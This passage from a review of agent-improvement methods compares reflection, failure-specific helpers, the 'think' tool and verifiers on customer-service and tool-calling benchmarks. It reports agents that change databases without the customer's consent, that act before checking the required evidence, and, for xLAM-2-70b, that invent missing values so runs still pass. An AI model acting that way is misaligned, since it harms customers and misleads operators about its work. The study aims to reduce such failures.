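*Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (Zhang, Chen and Feng, 2026) kept the number of retries fixed and changed the kind of reflection. Its agent uses a 7-billion-parameter model to read up to 50 conference papers and list the datasets each one mentions. The agent may retry a weak step twice. In one version, simple rules decide whether a result looks weak, for example because the list is empty. In the other, the model also writes a diagnosis.

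A fixed sequence of prompts with no reflection or retries produced 158 records. The version with rules, retries and a memory of earlier papers produced 165, and adding the model's diagnosis brought this to 168. Most of the small gain therefore came without the diagnosis, but the experiment does not separate the effects of the rules, the retries and the memory. Each version ran only once, and nobody checked the records against a complete list, so some of the additional ones may be wrong.

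A retry can be wasted. In one log, the agent found no datasets in a paper on the sample complexity of decision processes, gave its result a quality score of 0.10, and tried twice more with a longer extract, finding none either time. The paper appears from its title to be theoretical, so it may not have used any datasets.

### What the methods cost on τ-bench

IRMA, FAMA and reflection within a run all get one attempt per conversation, so retries cannot explain their gains on τ-bench. Extra computation might. Saeidi and colleagues report these average token counts for Qwen3-32B:

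| Method | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1,149 | 1,131 |
| FAMA | 2,617 | 2,440 |
| IRMA | 3,511 | 3,980 |
| ReAct with reasoning mode on | 5,730 | 4,623 |

Reasoning mode was also slower than IRMA, averaging 221 seconds on airline tasks and 190 on retail tasks. FAMA used more than twice as many tokens as plain ReAct, partly because its main agent generated about 1,800 tokens per airline task, over 50% more than under ReAct. Dividing average token use on retail tasks by the success rate gives about 3,000 tokens per successful run for ReAct, 6,000 for FAMA and 14,800 for IRMA. These figures exclude the policies and messages given to the helpers as input. They also count all generated tokens equally, although a token from the 72-billion-parameter helpers takes more compute to generate than one from the agent.

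Saeidi and colleagues report no token counts or running times for their reflection baseline, so it is unclear how much extra computation, if any, FAMA used to outperform it. Neither the IRMA tests nor the FAMA tests include a plain agent given the same amount of computation. Such an agent could draft each tool call several times and execute the most common version. Because it would execute only one draft of each call, this method would suit a live service.

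One of FAMA's results separates the effect of better information from that of additional model calls. For Qwen3-14B on retail tasks, the only helper was the memory module, which does not use a language model. FAMA still beat both ReAct and reflection, and neither a second attempt nor a larger helper can explain that gain. The diagnosis may not explain all of it, though, since a developer might try such a simple memory without analysing any failures.

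The best available figures for the overhead of reflection are the turn counts that Mishra and colleagues report for GPT-4o. In successful runs, the reflecting agent took 7.9 more turns than IRMA on retail tasks and 8.3 more on airline tasks, where it also took about five more than ReAct. The methods succeeded on partly different tasks, which could account for some of the gap. Turn counts are also a poor measure of computation, because IRMA may call two helpers for each customer message. However, extra turns make the customer wait through a longer conversation.

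### When an action cannot be undone

Retries are worth less in a shop than on a benchmark because some failures use up the chance to try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s and does lasting harm with probability h. Otherwise it fails harmlessly, with probability r = 1 − s − h, and the agent can try again. If the agent always knows when it has failed, its chance of success within k attempts is:

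s × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1))

If each attempt has a 50% chance of success (s = 0.5) and no chance of lasting harm, an agent allowed three attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time. If each attempt also has a 30% chance of lasting harm (h = 0.3), the success rate falls to 62%, and more attempts cannot raise it above s / (s + h), or 62.5%. The only way to do better is to make each attempt safer or more likely to succeed, which is what a rule checklist or a check before the tool call is meant to do.

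A real agent would do worse than this formula suggests, because most critical failures on τ-bench produce no error message. An agent that cannot tell success from failure may stop too early or repeat an action that has already worked, which can do harm, such as refunding the same customer twice.

SymTrace does not avoid this problem. Luan and colleagues point out that replaying a recorded success message neither recreates nor reverses a change in a live service. If a developer replayed the Mei Davis conversation from just before the return, the real order would still have the status "return requested", and Davis would have left the conversation.

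The replay could still be useful on a test copy of the shop with a database that resets. A developer could replay the conversation up to the return, add the rule that a return blocks later exchanges, and see whether the agent now asks the customer which of the two she prefers. Because the agent might ask by luck, the developer would need to run the replay several times with the rule and several times without it.

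## Whether the results hold on other benchmarks and stronger models

The direct comparison between reflection and failure-specific helpers used GPT-4o, four Qwen models and 165 customer-service tasks, so its results may apply to tool-using agents in general or only to models of middling strength on one benchmark. Reflection's results vary with the setting. It did not help the small model starchat-beta on programming problems, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score on VitaBench, and its effect on τ-bench did not grow with model size. Saeidi and colleagues call FAMA "a generalizable method" and tested it on two more benchmarks. Other researchers have since studied the failures of stronger models.

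### FAMA on τ-trait

τ-trait gives τ-bench's simulated customers varied personalities and adds two domains, telecom and telehealth. Saeidi and colleagues used only the new domains, which have 18 and 20 tasks. At pass^5, one task is therefore worth 5.6 points in telecom and 5 in telehealth. Each cell below shows pass^1, then pass^5, in percent:

| Domain and model | ReAct | Function calling | IRMA | FAMA |
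|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telehealth, 4B | 23.0 / 10.0 | 34.0 / 20.0 | 23.0 / 10.0 | 32.0 / 17.0 |
| Telehealth, 14B | 44.0 / 40.0 | 39.0 / 35.0 | 40.0 / 20.0 | 42.0 / 40.0 |
| Telehealth, 32B | 43.0 / 30.0 | 42.0 / 35.0 | 30.0 / 15.0 | 45.0 / 35.0 |
| Telehealth, 72B | 43.0 / 34.0 | 41.0 / 30.0 | 31.0 / 25.0 | 42.0 / 40.0 |
| Telecom, 4B | 15.6 / 5.6 | 37.0 / 21.0 | 38.0 / 16.0 | 39.0 / 17.0 |
| Telecom, 14B | 15.6 / 11.1 | 38.0 / 27.0 | 36.7 / 11.1 | 43.0 / 28.0 |
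| Telecom, 32B | 24.4 / 16.7 | 32.0 / 16.0 | 40.0 / 22.2 | 37.8 / 27.8 |
| Telecom, 72B | 51.1 / 22.2 | 44.0 / 27.0 | 44.4 / 22.2 | 52.0 / 39.0 |

FAMA had the best pass^1 in four of the eight cases. On telehealth, ReAct beat it with the 14B and 72B models, and function calling beat it with the 4B model. On telecom, IRMA beat it with the 32B model. FAMA's largest lead over the next-best method was five runs out of 90.

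At pass^5, function calling scored highest in both 4B cases, and FAMA tied for first on telehealth using the 14B and 32B models. With the 14B model on telecom, FAMA's 28% and function calling's 27% are probably both five tasks out of 18 (27.8%), rounded up in one case and down in the other. That leaves FAMA with three clear leads, each of one or two tasks. Some of the listed scores cannot be right. For example, FAMA's 17% with the 4B model on telehealth would be 3.4 tasks out of 20.

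FAMA's steadiness is more impressive than its wins. Its pass^1 score was always within about two points of the best method's, whereas ReAct scored only 15.6% with two of the models on telecom, and IRMA trailed FAMA by 15 points with the 32B model on telehealth.

### FAMA on ACEBench

ACEBench has 2,000 entries in English and Chinese that test whether a model makes correct function calls. Saeidi and colleagues used the 30 tasks in which an agent talks with a simulated user over several turns, about matters such as food delivery or phone messages. The agent solves a task only if the result matches the answer key in every detail. One task is worth 3.3 points, and the published scores fit a single run per task. Converted into tasks solved out of 30, they are:

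| Model | Basic agent | ReAct | Basic agent with FAMA | ReAct with FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 14B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 32B | 7 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 72B | 7 | 11 | 15 | 13 |

FAMA's headline gain of 27% on ACEBench comes from the 72B model, which solved 15 tasks instead of 7. With the 32B model, the basic agent did equally well with and without FAMA, and with the 14B model, FAMA raised ReAct's total from 6 tasks to 7. The 14B agent also followed the ideal sequence of calls less closely with FAMA (58.4% of steps) than with ReAct alone (61.3%).

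Across the four models, ReAct solved 24 of 120 tasks alone and 35 with FAMA. This is encouraging, though chance could account for part of the 11-task gap. The result is also stronger evidence for the helpers than for the diagnosis, because many developers would try a planner and a verifier, the helpers FAMA chose here, without analysing any failures.

Saeidi and colleagues ran their reflection baseline only on τ-bench, so their results on τ-trait and ACEBench do not show whether FAMA beats reflection on those benchmarks.

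### Qwen models that reason first

Saeidi and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main tests because these models produce long reasoning. They also argue that such models tend to be worse at calling tools.

A supplementary test on τ-bench used the thinking versions of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B and counted the runs that exceeded the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in. No plain ReAct run exceeded it. With the 32B model, FAMA exceeded it in 12 of 250 airline runs and 20 of 575 retail runs, while IRMA did so in 13 airline runs and 23 retail runs. With the 14B model, neither FAMA nor IRMA exceeded it more than eight times in either domain.

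The problem therefore comes from combining long reasoning with helpers, and it affected at most about 5% of runs. A developer could just as well keep the reasoning and drop the helpers. On airline tasks, Qwen3-32B with reasoning and no helpers did much better in *CAST* than the non-reasoning version did with FAMA. The comparison is rough but fair, since the two papers started from similar ReAct scores. The claim about poor tool calling also seems inconsistent with the researchers' choice of Qwen3-4B-Thinking as the agent when they compared simulated customers. They picked it because it performed about as well as larger models.

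### Anthropic's "think" tool

In March 2025, Anthropic published a τ-bench experiment that comes close to separating general reflection from specific guidance. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool, which lets the model write down a thought partway through a run. According to its definition, quoted in *The "think" tool* (Willison, 2025), the tool "will not obtain new information or change the database". It lets the model reconsider but gives no guidance on what to look for.

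For airline tasks, Anthropic also wrote a prompt with examples of how to think through a customer's request and an instruction to list the applicable rules before acting. This list is much like IRMA's checklist, except that the agent writes it itself.

| Setup, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Airline pass^1 | Airline pass^5 | Retail pass^1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.2% | 10.0% | 78.3% |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 16.0% | 77.0% |
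| "Think" tool | 40.4% | 10.0% | 81.2% |
| "Think" tool and airline prompt | 58.4% | 34.0% | not tested |

(Anthropic's text gives slightly different airline figures, 37.0% for the baseline and 57.0% for the tool with the prompt.)

The tool alone raised the airline average by seven points but did not improve consistency, as the number of tasks solved in every run stayed at five out of 50. Adding the prompt raised that number to 17. Reflection had a similar effect on GPT-4o. In retail, however, Claude gained three points from the tool without any guidance, which Anthropic attributes to the retail policy being easier to follow.

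The experiment did not test the airline prompt without the tool. The prompt might have worked just as well if the model had listed the rules in ordinary text.

Anthropic later added a note to the post recommending extended thinking, Claude's built-in reasoning, over the "think" tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved. Developers therefore usually no longer had to add a general reflection step to Claude themselves. The note contains no mention of the policy prompt, which had produced most of the airline gain.

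### Where stronger models stand

The telecom part of τ²-bench leaves almost no room for improvement, with LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* listing Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. Airline and retail leave more room. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) reports scores of 86.0% on airline and 77.2% on retail for GPT-5.4, and 82.0% and 86.8% for the older GPT-5.

Scores from different sources are hard to compare because developers change the test. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), for example, reports results on corrected airline tasks, and on retail and telecom tasks with an extra instruction that stops the simulated customers from ending conversations wrongly.

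The setup matters at least as much for weaker models. With function calling, Qwen3-14B scored 62.0% on τ²-bench's airline tasks in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but 14.0% on τ-bench's airline tasks in the FAMA experiments. Corrected tasks, a different simulated customer or the reasoning setting may explain the 48-point gap, which is about twice FAMA's largest gain over any baseline on τ-bench. This is a good reason to get the basic setup right before adding helpers.

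The best agents still fail about half of the banking tasks that Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, added in τ³-bench. These tasks are harder because the agent must find the relevant rules in a large and messy collection of documents before it acts. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the best score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. Scores have risen quickly since Sierra assessed Claude Opus 4.7 and put the remaining gap to a perfect score at about 63 points.

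### How newer agents fail

Stronger models might make reflection and failure-specific helpers unnecessary, because they make fewer mistakes and already reconsider their plans. Or their failures might become rarer but still fall into categories that a developer can address. The 2026 failure studies offer some evidence for both views.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 rarely change the database without the customer's consent, a common failure in Qwen3-14B. The τ²-bench policy requires explicit consent before every change, though the score doesn't depend on it. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge how often agents complied. Qwen3-14B got consent for 29% of its airline changes and 34% of its retail changes, GPT-5 for at least 98% in both domains, and GPT-5.4 for all of them, although it was judging itself. A checklist that reminds GPT-5.4 to ask for confirmation would therefore not help.

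Other failures persist, and not always in the older model. Zhao and colleagues also tested BFCL conversations in which a function or a parameter is missing. The agent should refuse in the first situation and ask the user in the second. They counted how often each model did so at least once in a conversation, using cues in its text:

| Model | Refused, function missing | Asked, parameter missing | Overall BFCL accuracy |
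|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.0% | 97.5% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.5% | 44.0% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.5% | 85.0% | 41.1% |
| xLAM-2-70b | 17.0% | 8.5% | 77.5% |

GPT-5.4 refused more often than GPT-5 but asked less than half as often. This supports Saeidi and colleagues' advice to diagnose the model one plans to use, even if it is among the strongest. Knowing a model's size was not enough either. Accuracy on conversations with a missing parameter rose from 26.5% for the 4B version of Qwen3 to 41.0% for the 32B version, but the share in which the model asked stayed between 78.5% and 84.0%.

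xLAM-2-70b, an open model trained specifically to call tools, had the best accuracy of all 26 models while almost never asking or refusing. It tends to make up the missing value or call the missing function anyway. The benchmark supplies what was missing on the next turn, the conversation recovers, and the run passes. FAMA would not detect this habit, because its analysts read only runs that scored 0.

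In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on SafeActBench, which has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. For example, an agent asked to refund a duplicate charge must first establish that this particular charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and how much it was. An amount read from a different charge does not count as evidence, even if the two amounts are the same.

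The agents usually made the right decision once they had the facts. Given the details of a case and a proposed action, Claude Opus 5 judged correctly whether to go ahead 97.7% of the time. When it had to investigate and carry out a single action itself, it succeeded in 60.3% of cases. These two tests used different cases, but Lin and colleagues gave three agents both kinds of test on the same cases and found a larger gap, with at least 95% correct judgements and at most 52% successful runs.

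In the single-action SafeActBench runs where the agent acted, the main error was acting too early. Claude Opus 5 acted before it had all the required evidence in 39% of these runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 46%. When they acted with complete evidence, they got the action right 100% and 97% of the time, respectively. IRMA's FACT prompt targets the same error in GPT-4o. SafeActBench is stricter than τ-bench, though, because a correct refund still fails if the agent did not check the evidence first.

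Failures also cluster on CAR-bench, a test for in-car assistants. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80% of ordinary tasks in all three runs, but only 48% of tasks designed to expose invented information and 46% of those with ambiguous requests. For GPT-5, the figures were 66%, 60% and 36%.

On this evidence, some failure categories disappear in stronger models but others remain, and the mix varies from model to model. The evidence does not show whether helpers would fix the remaining failures.

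### Additions tried on stronger models

No 2026 study appears to have compared general reflection with failure-specific helpers on a current frontier model, though a few experiments come close.

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. They first compared how much different mistakes affect the odds of success. For GPT-5 on airline tasks, each missing or extra call that changes the database multiplied the odds by 0.13, which would lower an agent's chance of success from 75% to 28%. A missing or extra lookup multiplied the odds by only 0.96. Part of this difference arises because τ-bench scores the final state of the database. Developers can still use the result to focus their checks on calls that change the database, which make up only 14% to 18% of steps.

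SABER acts at those steps. A second model describes the planned change in plain language, asks the customer to confirm it, and adds a short reminder of the relevant rules. It also condenses old parts of the conversation. The reminder is called "targeted reflection", but it resembles IRMA's checklist more than a critique. In relative terms, SABER raised the Qwen model's success by 28% on airline tasks and 11% on retail tasks, and Claude's by 9% and 7%.

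These results show that reasoning models can still benefit from targeted additions. However, the customer's answer is information from outside the model, and GPT-5.4 already asks for it before every change, so SABER might add less to that model. Cuadron and colleagues also estimate that faulty tasks cap the original airline score at roughly 70%, which leaves a strong model little room to improve, so they released a corrected version of the benchmark.

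Zhao and colleagues tested two interventions on GPT-5.4 and five smaller models. In the first, when an agent stopped calling tools on a task that needed them, the program removed its last message, showed it what the tools had done so far and had it try again. On ordinary requests, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 11.5 points, lowered ToolACE-2-8B's by 21 and changed GPT-5.4's by half a point. The second intervention put a fixed refusal in place of calls the agent should not have made. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 4.5 points where a function was missing and 10.5 where a parameter was missing.

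GPT-5.4 improved with a correction aimed at one of its weak categories, but not with another chance to review its work. However, the program used the benchmark's labels to decide when the agent should refuse a request. A company has no such labels, and a helper that guessed wrong would turn away customers whose requests the agent could have handled.

Lin and colleagues ran a small test of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash in which a record needed for the decision was unavailable. A general warning, that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe, had no clear effect on any of the models. When the researchers showed the agents the relevant tool results, the number of cases in which they acted anyway fell from 23 to 18 of 43 for DeepSeek, from 20 to 14 for GLM and from 23 to 13 for Qwen. Only Qwen's drop was clearly larger than chance would produce. These results are weak evidence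 that specific information helps more than general caution.

A separate check can also help strong agents on tasks they can attempt several times. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each command-line task in a set, and another model, the verifier, chose among them, which raised success from 83.1% to 86.5%. At least one attempt was correct on 92.1% of tasks, so the verifier achieved less than half of the possible gain. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a verifier with only 4 billion parameters, trained for the job, reached 90.2% on a similar set, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts. Neither method would suit a live refund, which an agent can attempt only once.
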